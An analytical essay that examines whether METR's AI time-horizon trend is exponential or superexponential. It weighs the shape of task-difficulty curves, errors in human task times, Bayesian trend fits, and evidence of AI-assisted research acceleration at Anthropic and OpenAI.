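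- Its true 50% horizon crosses the whole stretch and grows by 5.7 doublings.
- A straight-line fit with a shared slope reports growth of 2.6 doublings.
- If D had no flat stretch, the same logit would have added 1.7 doublings.

The straight-line fit misses most of the jump because it sets the horizon to match the AI's total number of successes. On tasks in the flat stretch, the success rate rises only from 38% to 62%, so the total rises modestly while the true horizon jumps. If D turned flat among month-long tasks, METR's usual method would show much less than half of the sudden growth that the forecasters predict, even if METR had enough of those tasks.

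### Difficulty estimated from AI results alone

*BRIDGE*, by Liu and colleagues, estimates task difficulty without using data on how long tasks take humans. It combines results on 170 METR tasks with results from four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (professional work from 44 occupations) and Cybench (cybersecurity challenges). Results were available for 51% of the possible pairs of AI and task.

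On METR's tasks, which ranged from about a second to 16 hours, difficulty rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). Each unit of difficulty corresponds to a 2.26-fold increase in human time. This is better evidence for a straight D than the theoretical argument in the same paper, which assumes that horizons grow exponentially.

An R² of 0.81 shows that longer tasks are reliably harder, but it is little evidence about curvature. If tasks were spread evenly over 17 doublings with no scatter, a straight line fitted to a curve with Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch would have an R² of about 0.96, and one fitted to the 10% rule as it runs towards its ceiling would have an R² of about 0.95. With realistic scatter, a truly straight relationship and these two curves would all give about the same R², so the two papers don't contradict each other.

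The line is also poorly supported for the longest tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest AIs with results on METR's tasks in this dataset, had a horizon of about an hour, so difficulty estimates for much longer tasks have to rely on rare successes. If no AI passes a task, the results show that it is hard but not how hard, so Liu and colleagues dropped such tasks from Cybench.

They tested the line on tasks outside METR's set. For Cybench, they compared the human times predicted from AI results with the time the first human team took to solve each challenge. The predictions were within a factor of two for 92.3% of the tasks, with an R² of 0.45. For SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks have only rough time brackets such as "15 minutes to 1 hour", the typical prediction rose with each longer bracket. So a line fitted to one collection of tasks works tolerably on two others, both technical.

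The difficulty estimates are also stable. When the researchers deleted half of their results and refitted, the new difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the old ones. But a rank correlation measures only how well the order of the tasks is preserved, and bending D doesn't change that order.

They used the straight line to convert each AI's ability into hours, and from this estimated that horizons double about every six months. That estimate is just the growth of ability expressed in units of time, so it adds no evidence on this point.

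### Where length says little about difficulty

Outside METR's own tasks, the link between length and difficulty is sometimes much weaker. In its study of other domains, METR used existing benchmarks to measure how many logits AIs lose each time task length doubles. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, AIs lose far more than the 0.6 logits typical of METR's tasks. METR suspects that the hard problems there are harder for reasons that have little to do with length.

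At the other extreme, questions about videos get only slightly harder as the videos get longer. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a loss of about 0.14 logits per doubling of length. METR extrapolated that its success rate would stay above 50% until videos exceeded 1,000 minutes. To check whether irrelevant footage explained this weak effect, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Success fell by 0.9 percentage points per doubling of that length, and the margin of error included zero.

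METR's explanation is that a question about a long video usually requires no more steps than a question about a short one. A video's length also doesn't measure how long a person needs to answer the question, since they can skip through it. METR decided that a time horizon doesn't mean much when difficulty rises by less than 0.25 logits per doubling of task length, and left out benchmarks where most AIs fell below that limit.

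Only one of these results looks like the flattening that the forecasters predict. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, task length affected GPT-4 Turbo's performance a lot but had little effect on the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Strong AIs may have reached a flat part of D, but the result could equally come from faulty questions, which even a perfect AI would get "wrong" at every length. METR lists this as something to investigate. The question set is also small and covers a narrow range of lengths. On LiveCodeBench, METR's own tasks and a mock version of the AIME maths competition, strong and weak AIs lost about the same number of logits per doubling of task length.

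SWE-Lancer is more puzzling, because its tasks resemble METR's. This OpenAI benchmark has more than 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork, worth over $1 million in total. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the programming jobs and 44.9% of the managerial ones, in which it had to pick the best proposal. It would have earned $403,000, roughly 40% of the money. If it had failed mainly on expensive jobs, its share of the money should have been lower.

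METR likewise found no significant correlation between a job's price range and o1's success. Kwa, in his note for METR, says he would have expected price to be a decent stand-in for engineering hours and still doesn't know why it doesn't predict success. Price may be a poor stand-in, since clients also pay for urgency or scarce expertise. SWE-Lancer has no timed attempts, so it can't show that D is flat for freelance programming.

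### Office tasks judged by workers

The largest body of evidence for a flat D comes from ordinary jobs. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do at work, had GPT-5 write short scenarios based on them, and collected written answers from 41 AIs. People with experience in each occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 and reported how long the task would take a person. An answer counted as a success if it scored 7 or more, meaning a manager would accept it without edits.

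Across more than 60,000 ratings, success fell by only 0.27 logits for each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human, or about 0.08 per doubling. This rate of decline was nearly constant for tasks ranging from about a minute to more than a week. In half of the 22 job families, the decline was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

For comparison, Mertens and colleagues re-analysed METR's original data and got 1.08 logits per tenfold increase in task length, or 0.33 per doubling. METR's own figure is about 0.6 per doubling. The figures probably differ because METR fitted a separate curve to each AI, while Mertens and colleagues fitted one curve to all of them. A single curve through AIs as unequal as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is shallower than any of the separate curves. The true gap between the two kinds of task is therefore probably about sevenfold, rather than the fourfold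 gap in the paper.

Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for why their slope is shallower than METR's. Their data includes no tasks that take only seconds, but removing the shortest tasks from METR's data hardly changed its slope. Fitting a separate curve to each AI in their own data didn't produce steep slopes either. Errors in the workers' time estimates would make the slope look too shallow, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope of 1.08 into 0.27. They think it matters more that METR's tasks are relatively deterministic software and research problems, while theirs are open-ended and cover many kinds of work.

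The subject matter can't be the whole explanation. In the "Computer and Mathematical" job family, the slope was 0.29 per tenfold increase in task length, almost the same as the average. Even in that family, the tasks had an unusual format. The scenario contained all the necessary information in about 150 words, and the AI replied once, in no more than 700 words. It never had to open a file, run a program or deal with the consequences of an earlier mistake. A 20-hour job whose result fits on two pages is unusual, and it leaves out most of what makes long projects hard. The flat slope shows that an AI can often write an acceptable summary of long work, but it is weak evidence about whether an AI could carry out that work.

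Two other results from the study bear on whether D flattens for better AIs. AIs from 2025 had almost exactly the same slope as those from 2023 and 2024, so newer AIs improved about equally at all lengths. Larger AIs had a slightly steeper slope than smaller ones (0.32 against 0.23 per tenfold increase), because their advantage was greatest on short tasks. If scale brought general skills that help mainly on long tasks, we would expect the opposite, but the format of these tasks left little chance to use such skills.

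### Flatter curves and faster doubling

The doubling time is the steepness of D divided by the yearly growth in ability, so a flatter D should give faster growth in horizons for the same progress. For the leading AIs in the survey by Mertens and colleagues, the log-odds of success rose by 0.411 a year and fell by 0.308 per tenfold increase in task length, or 0.093 per doubling. Dividing 0.093 by 0.411 gives a doubling time of 0.226 years, or 2.7 months, which matches the one they report.

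The table combines their figures with METR's original ones. METR's figures are a loss of 0.6 logits per doubling of task length and a doubling time of about seven months, which together imply a gain of 1.03 logits a year.

| | Ability growth of 0.41 logits a year | Ability growth of 1.03 logits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.093 logits lost per doubling of length | 2.7 months (Mertens and colleagues) | 1.1 months |
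| 0.6 logits lost per doubling of length | 17.5 months | 7 months (METR's original tasks) |

Measured in logits, AIs improved less than half as fast on the office tasks as on METR's, yet their time horizon there doubled more than twice as fast. The entire difference comes from the flatness of the office tasks' success curve. When a success curve is almost flat, a slight upward shift greatly lengthens the task at which it crosses 50%. Mertens and colleagues warn about this and prefer to describe progress by success rates. On tasks of an hour and a half, the success rate rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to just over 70% in late 2025, which sounds much less dramatic than a time horizon doubling every 2.7 months.

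The horizons also become hard to interpret. The fitted equation gives a leading AI released in August 2025 a 50% horizon of about 1,300 hours and an 80% horizon of two or three minutes. GPT-5, released that month, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tasks. Under METR's rule about weak relationships, no time horizon should be calculated from these data.

A second check comes from METR's study of other domains, where METR had to assume a slope of 0.6 for benchmarks that publish only an overall score. When it applied the same slope to LiveCodeBench, where it knew the real slope was much steeper, the horizon appeared to grow too fast. The calculations with the assumed and real slopes used the same scores, so the flatter slope alone produced the extra growth.

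METR's comparison between domains is less useful for this purpose. Horizons in software, maths and science doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. We would expect this if D were higher at every task length in that domain but no steeper. But METR had to assume the slope there, so the similar growth rates can't confirm this explanation.

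Superexponential growth would require D to get flatter as tasks get longer, and neither the office tasks nor METR's longer software tasks show this. But if a benchmark took its short tasks from a steep domain and its long tasks from a flat one, D would appear to bend even though it was straight in both.

### Errors in human time

Any measurement of D also depends on the human times, which contain large errors. In his note for METR, Alexander Barry compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and found that about 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length. The factor is 4 for researchers' estimates. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but a task with only an estimate has no attempts to average.

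Random errors of this size can make D appear to flatten when it doesn't. If the longest tasks in a set really take 16 hours, but researchers estimate a few of them at 30, D will appear to level off between 16 and 30 hours, because those tasks are no harder than other 16-hour tasks. Barry thinks the estimated lengths of most of the longest tasks in METR's set are probably too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

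Barry tried two corrections. Capping all task lengths at 8 hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by 10–15%. He then added extra noise to the human times and extrapolated backwards from the resulting changes to estimate the horizons with no noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon by 36% with METR's usual equation but by only 6% with a shared slope. The horizons of AIs older than Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed. If the correction is right, noise has inflated only the newest horizons, and some of the apparent acceleration in horizons is an artefact. Barry puts little trust in the exact figures. When he doubled the noise, the horizon of Opus 4.6 sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled.

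The curve is uncertain for long tasks even if one accepts the human times. Barry fitted about a dozen other kinds of curve to each AI's results. Some allowed for occasional failures on even trivial tasks, some approached 0% and 100% much more slowly than the logistic curve, and some, such as a rolling average, used no formula. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the results do little to constrain any of these curves at the longest task lengths.

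A few tasks can also affect the estimated horizon as much as the choice of curve does. When Barry removed the 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The main cause was RE-Bench, a group of five long machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry believes the good results are genuine.

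Another difficulty is that METR's human times leave out people who failed. In its study of other domains, METR corrected for this where it could, for example by dividing the times for a computer-use benchmark by the human success rate of 72%. On METR's own tasks, testers succeeded about 50% of the time at an hour and a half and slightly more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, so the same correction would change those lengths to 3 hours and nearly 60 hours. The distance between them would grow from 3 doublings to 4.3, and a steepness of 0.6 logits per doubling would fall to about 0.42. METR doesn't correct its own task times this way because many of its testers failed for reasons that don't apply to AIs. A partial correction might still be justified, and it would make D flatter at the long end.

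Systematic errors in the estimates are harder to detect. In his note for METR, Kwa relays his colleague Tom Cunningham's point that most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, so METR could be misjudging how much growth accelerated in 2025 if it consistently over- or underestimates their length. Suppose D really rises by 0.6 logits per doubling of task length and ability rises by 1.2 logits a year, so that horizons double every six months. If researchers record 4-hour tasks as 8-hour tasks but get one-hour tasks right, D will seem to rise by only 0.4 logits per doubling between those lengths, and horizons will seem to double every four months as AIs move through that range. If researchers instead record 16-hour tasks as 8-hour tasks, horizons will seem to double every eight months, which could hide a real acceleration.

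Kwa defends the original trend by arguing that METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with length would barely change the long-run doubling time. He is right about the average over 13 doublings, which an error of one doubling changes by about 8%. But the claim about superexponential growth concerns the last few doublings, and an error of one doubling over three changes the apparent steepness by a third.

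## The record of time horizons over time: can it tell the two kinds of growth apart?

Acceleration means that the doubling time is getting shorter, which a long-run average can't show, even if it is reliable. METR's Time Horizon 1.1, a January 2026 revision that added longer tasks, gives a different doubling time for each starting date.

| AIs included in the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
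|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | ×3.6 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | ×6.9 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | ×17 |

*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the revision, gives a rounder, more cautious estimate of about tenfold growth a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

Because the three periods overlap, these numbers could come from either superexponential growth or a single change of pace. Suppose horizons grew at one exponential rate until 2024 and at a faster one afterwards. A trend line starting in 2019 would average the two rates, one starting in 2023 would include less of the slow period, and one starting in 2024 would include none of it. After a single change of pace, the next doubling would take as long as the last one, whereas under smooth acceleration it would take less time.

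Separating the two histories requires comparing doubling times within the period since 2024. METR has estimated horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released February 2025), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon doubled about every 89 days between the first two releases and about every 104 days between the last two, which would be a slight slowdown.

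### Corrections to the series

That comparison mixes horizons estimated before and after METR corrected its fitting procedure. Until March 2026, the procedure included a penalty that made every AI's success curve slightly too shallow. Barry explains in his note for METR that this tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak AIs and raise those of strong ones, so it exaggerated growth. Removing the penalty reduced recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

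A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If it applied only to the newest AIs, it would lengthen the doubling time since 2024 from 89 days to roughly 93. But it can turn a slowdown between two half-years into an acceleration. Opus 4.6's horizon of 719 minutes already includes the correction, while GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes does not. If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20%, to 171 minutes, the doubling time would be 108 days in the first half-year and 88 days in the second.

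Long-run averages are much more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimated how uncertainty in human task times affects the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but a change that raises all horizons by about the same proportion has little effect on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR's stronger testers had taken the harder tasks. If they had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short for an average tester, and METR would have understated how fast horizons grew.

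### The measurement ceiling

The newest AIs would give the best evidence on whether the trend bends at long task lengths, but their horizons are the least certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about eleven months of growth at the pace since 2024. If GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes, the doubling time over the following half-year could be anything from 43 days to just over a year.

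METR reported only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, the next AI to set a record. A lower bound can't show whether the trend bends, because METR would report "at least 16 hours" whether the true horizon was 20 hours or 200. METR also published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but said they were not robust.

METR had anticipated the problem. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, so METR needed longer tasks as AIs improved. But the number of timed human attempts didn't keep up. A statistician who works with METR wrote in a discussion of Moss's post that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times measured from actual human attempts.

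In November 2026, METR extended the tasks again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from public AIs on skills relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include more open-ended work and some tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but when METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

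This extension allows a test at longer task lengths, but two problems described earlier remain. Errors in the estimated human times could create or hide a bend, and METR's usual chart tracks ability too closely to show whether D stays straight.

### An early test of a forecast

People could check a prediction from the *AI 2027* graph without waiting for month-long tasks. When METR published GPT-5's results in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, up from 20 minutes for o3 and Claude Opus 4. A commenter pointed out that the graph's superexponential curve reached 4 hours by the end of 2025, which would have required more than three doublings in under five months. The commenter saw the GPT-5 result as strong evidence against the curve.

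The curve was too fast for 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80% horizon of 42 minutes by METR's estimate. Yet *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critical essay from November 2026, reads METR's 80% chart as showing 4 hours for Mythos Preview in early 2026. That AI reached the predicted horizon a few months late, on a different version of the tasks. One or two AIs are too few to choose a growth curve, since someone who would have rejected this one in August 2025 might have been impressed by it the next spring.

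### Moss's four curves

Moss's reanalysis from February 2026 uses all the results at once. His method is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a probability distribution for every unknown quantity (the prior) and updates it using the data. In his model, each task's difficulty is a straight-line function of the logarithm of the time humans take to do it, plus a deviation specific to that task. Each AI's ability follows a trend over release dates, also with its own deviation.

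Moss tried four shapes for the trend in ability: a straight line, a quadratic curve that speeds up, a power law that can speed up or slow down, and a curve that levels off at a ceiling. The table shows the average date at which the 50% horizon reaches each of two lengths, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
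| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

A time horizon doubles about 10.5 times in growing from a month to 125 years. These doublings take an average of 4.4 months each on the linear trend, 2.8 on the power law and 2.4 on the quadratic. Yet all four trends fit the existing results about equally well. Moss compared them using a standard score for how well a trend predicts results that weren't used to fit it. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, which he considers too little to choose between them. The average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.067 for all four.

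The results couldn't rule out that ability was about to level off, but they counted against slower-than-exponential growth, at least within the power-law family. The linear trend gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1 months.

Moss also fitted a curve in which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. His probability distribution for that date was practically the same as his prior, so the record up to the end of 2025 contained almost no information about when the horizon might become infinite, or whether it would. Forecasters who give such a date are relying on other arguments.

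Even these wide ranges are too narrow, as Moss acknowledges, because he treated human times as exact. He also didn't test how much the results depend on the priors, which AI coding tools had chosen for him. The priors matter little for describing the past, where data are plentiful, but they could matter more for dates far in the future.

All four fits assume that D is a straight line, so any bend in them has to come from ability. The quadratic fit is therefore not evidence against the forecasters' explanation, in which ability rises steadily and D flattens.

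### The AIs before 2024

Kwa objected that Moss had used only the results from Time Horizon 1.1, even though METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019. A curve that accelerates sharply after 2024 should have been much flatter before then, so the results from older AIs might rule it out. Kwa guessed that the linear trend and a power law only slightly faster than linear would fit the whole period best.

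Moss combined the old and new data and refitted all four trends. Their scores moved even closer together, to within about 3 points. But adding the older AIs also revealed a kink in the series around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in mid-2024, which a single smooth trend fits poorly.

A natural fifth candidate is two straight lines joined at a kink. Moss didn't fit this model because each run took a long time, and he doubts that such old AIs help much with forecasting. But it is the main alternative to smooth acceleration. It would explain the shrinking doubling times in METR's table while predicting exponential growth from now on, so a comparison that leaves it out can't show that growth is superexponential.

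### What an 80% horizon refers to

Moss's post also prompted a debate about higher success rates. He estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for a typical task of a given length, but at only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random from those of the same length, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. METR's estimate was about 15 minutes.

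Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task version, since METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together. Moss accepted that he had been wrong to say METR's horizons were for typical tasks, though he doubts that they fit either definition. The statistician who works with METR built another Bayesian version and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AIs. The difference may come from the tasks whose human times are estimated, because Moss's fit counts errors in those estimates as differences in difficulty.

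The choice of definition changes today's horizon far more than it changes the forecast. The two definitions differ by a factor of 26 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 4.7 doublings. At 4.3 months each, those doublings take 20 months, so on the linear trend Moss's date for a 125-year horizon at 80% success moves from December 2032 to August 2034. On the quadratic trend it moves by only ten months, because the horizon is doubling faster by then.

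### Why the pace increased around 2024

The faster pace since 2024 could come from a flatter D or from faster growth in ability, and there is some evidence on each.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes can't explain much of the acceleration on METR's chart. It is the only known candidate for an easier part of D, and the best AIs' horizons were in that range when the pace increased. But the horizon still doubled about every 97 days as it grew from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to twelve with Claude Opus 4.6, a range where Nguyen and Fithian's curve is close to straight. METR's straight-line method also hides most of the effect of a flat stretch.

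Other measures suggest that ability began growing faster. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. If horizon growth rose from threefold to tenfold a year, horizons doubled 2.1 times as often. A 1.9-fold increase in the growth rate of ability would explain nearly all of that, and D would have to be only about 10% less steep to explain the rest. If METR's doubling time instead fell from seven months to 89 days, horizons doubled 2.4 times as often, and D would have to be about a fifth less steep. Given the uncertainty in all these rates, neither reduction in D's steepness is clearly different from zero.

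Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, so they suit reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for successful attempts. A fourth metric, based on the WeirdML set of machine-learning puzzles, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before AIs were trained to reason. METR's tasks are also mostly programming problems with automatic scoring, so the acceleration in horizons may be partly specific to this kind of work.

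OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's measurements of how well its successive models predict unseen text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the data, notes that this skill hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. This suggests that almost all of OpenAI's progress over those years came from later training and from reasoning before answering. However, Ord suspects that this lack of change may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it used little test text.

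A new training method can raise the pace temporarily. While reinforcement learning takes up a small part of the computing budget, developers can expand it much faster than the budget itself. Going from 1% to 50% of the budget is a 50-fold increase, but after that its share can at most double. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If it is right, the doubling time will get longer again, which we wouldn't expect if D were permanently flattening.

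### Growth in proportion to computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link horizons directly to computing power. In their model, spending on computing power also improves algorithms, because it lets researchers run experiments. Because horizons and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they deduce that the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of computing power. If computing power grew half as fast, horizons would take twice as long to double.

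This amounts to assuming that D is straight and that ability rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in computing power. If D flattens instead, each doubling requires a smaller gain in ability, which could make up for slower growth in computing power. The two views' predictions therefore differ most for the years after investment slows.

The record so far is not enough to tell the two kinds of growth apart. If two quantities each grow at a constant rate, the ratio of their growth rates is constant, whether or not one causes the other. A real test requires a period in which the growth rate of computing power changes noticeably. Horizons have also grown faster since 2024, which fits poorly with the argument's assumption that their growth rate was constant up to 2025.

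### AI-assisted research since late 2025

A second acceleration may have begun in October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an 11-week investigation inside the company. Its main measurement, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's AIs on the company's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

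METR compared the new pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, so the new acceleration would be in addition to the one in 2024. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research, though METR considers this estimate very uncertain. It also reports METR's reservations that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

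Analysts also disagree about whether the pace changed or the scores jumped once. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's assessment, concedes that Anthropic's public AIs alone are compatible with one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but this is hard to maintain once the unreleased AIs are added. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that a jump combined with a 1.63-fold increase in pace also matches the data well. A jump would make every later horizon arrive the same number of months early, while a faster pace would bring longer horizons forward by more months than shorter ones.

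Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to determine by how much. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

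Whatever its cause, this is a change in how fast ability grows, and it would shorten doubling times even if D were straight. dprkay's post gives the recent trend as 29 index points a year. *The Most Important Charts* offers a rule of thumb of about five points per doubling of the 80% horizon, which implies 5.8 doublings a year, or one every 63 days. The same rule gives one doubling every 120 days at the earlier pace. Both figures assume that every doubling takes five points, so they can't show whether doublings are starting to take fewer points.

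### Index points per doubling

A more direct check is to count how many index points each doubling took. If the index measures ability, this count is the steepness of D in index units. Based on published values, a doubling of the 50% horizon took about 4.2 points between GPT-4 and o3, 3.5 between o3 and GPT-5, and 3.2 between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

That is the direction the forecasters expect. The first interval is centred on tasks of about 20 minutes and the last on tasks of about six and a half hours, which are 4.25 doublings apart. A fall from 4.2 to 3.2 over those doublings means each was about 6% easier than the one before. Under the 10% rule, the number would have fallen to 2.7.

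The pattern disappears under reasonable changes to the horizons. METR's horizons for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are 214 and 719 minutes, which are 1.75 doublings apart. At 3.2 index points per doubling, that is a gain of about 5.6 points. The table keeps that gain fixed and changes the horizons.

| Horizons used | Doublings from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 | Index points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.75 | 3.2 |
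| GPT-5 lowered by 20%, the most the March correction allows | 2.07 | 2.7 |
| Opus 4.6 after Barry's adjustment for noisy human times | 1.10 | 5.1 |
| Opus 4.6 on private tasks only | 1.01 | 5.5 |
| Opus 4.6 at the low end of its interval (5 hours) | 0.49 | 11.5 |
| Opus 4.6 at the high end of its interval (66 hours) | 4.21 | 1.3 |

The March correction alone could strengthen the apparent flattening enough to match the 10% rule exactly. Either of the next two adjustments reverses the flattening, making recent doublings look harder than earlier ones. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to allow anything from a dramatic flattening to a steep upward bend, even ignoring the uncertainty in GPT-5's horizon and in the index.

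The middle figure, from o3 to GPT-5, is just as fragile because it covers less than one doubling. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 2 hours 17 minutes, a gap of 0.57 doublings. The gap is about 0.8 doublings on the revised tasks. Using the original horizons would raise the figure from 3.5 points per doubling to about 5.

The rule of thumb for the 80% horizon, five points per doubling, is higher than any of the three figures for the 50% horizon. If these figures are right, the 50% horizon has been doubling more often than the 80% horizon. Steady ability growth on a flattening D would produce this pattern. But METR's estimates of the 80% horizon are especially sensitive to occasional failures on short tasks, so the difference may reflect the shape of the fitted curves instead.

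### How independent the index is

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's method, which applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. The index uses neither METR's horizons nor human completion times, so it can rise steadily while horizons accelerate. That makes it a better measure of ability for this purpose than anything calculated from METR's chart.

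The index isn't fully independent of METR's horizons, though. Many of its benchmarks test programming and mathematics, and developers train on similar problems. If reinforcement learning improves performance on all automatically scored tasks, the index and METR's horizons will accelerate together, even if AIs improve less at other work.

Like other scales from item response theory, the index also depends on an assumed logistic curve. New benchmarks replace old ones that have become too easy, so points gained in 2023 and 2026 come from mostly different tests. A 25% error in the spacing between old and new AIs would be enough to produce the whole apparent fall from 4.2 points per doubling to 3.2.

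### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

Companies' internal records avoid some of the problems with benchmarks but have others of their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks of various lengths in March and October 2026. Converting these success rates to logits shows how much the agents improved at each length.

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain |
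|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% (−1.21 logits) | 46% (−0.16 logits) | 1.05 logits |
| 4–8 hours | 13% (−1.90 logits) | 35% (−0.62 logits) | 1.28 logits |
| Loss per doubling of length | 0.69 logits | 0.46 logits | |

Extending a straight line through the two points for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled in about five months, compared with METR's 89 days. The average gain of 1.17 logits in seven months is equivalent to 2.0 logits a year, compared with about 2.5 on METR's tasks, assuming a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of 89 days.

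The horizons are also much shorter than those on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at about 9 minutes for Google's. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap is expected because company researchers know their own code and work faster than METR's testers. A constant ratio between the horizons wouldn't affect the doubling time, but according to the essay, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend from June to October.

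If the tasks had stayed the same and every AI had the same slope, the difference in logits between the two lengths would have been the same in both months, whatever the shape of D. The fall from 0.69 to 0.46 must therefore come from a change in the AIs' slope, a change in the tasks, or errors in the estimates, so the larger gain on the longer tasks doesn't support a flattening D.

The tasks could plausibly have changed, because OpenAI's researchers choose what to give their agents. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running trained AIs. If researchers handed over more long but routine monitoring jobs in October than in March, the success rate on long tasks would rise even if the AIs hadn't improved.
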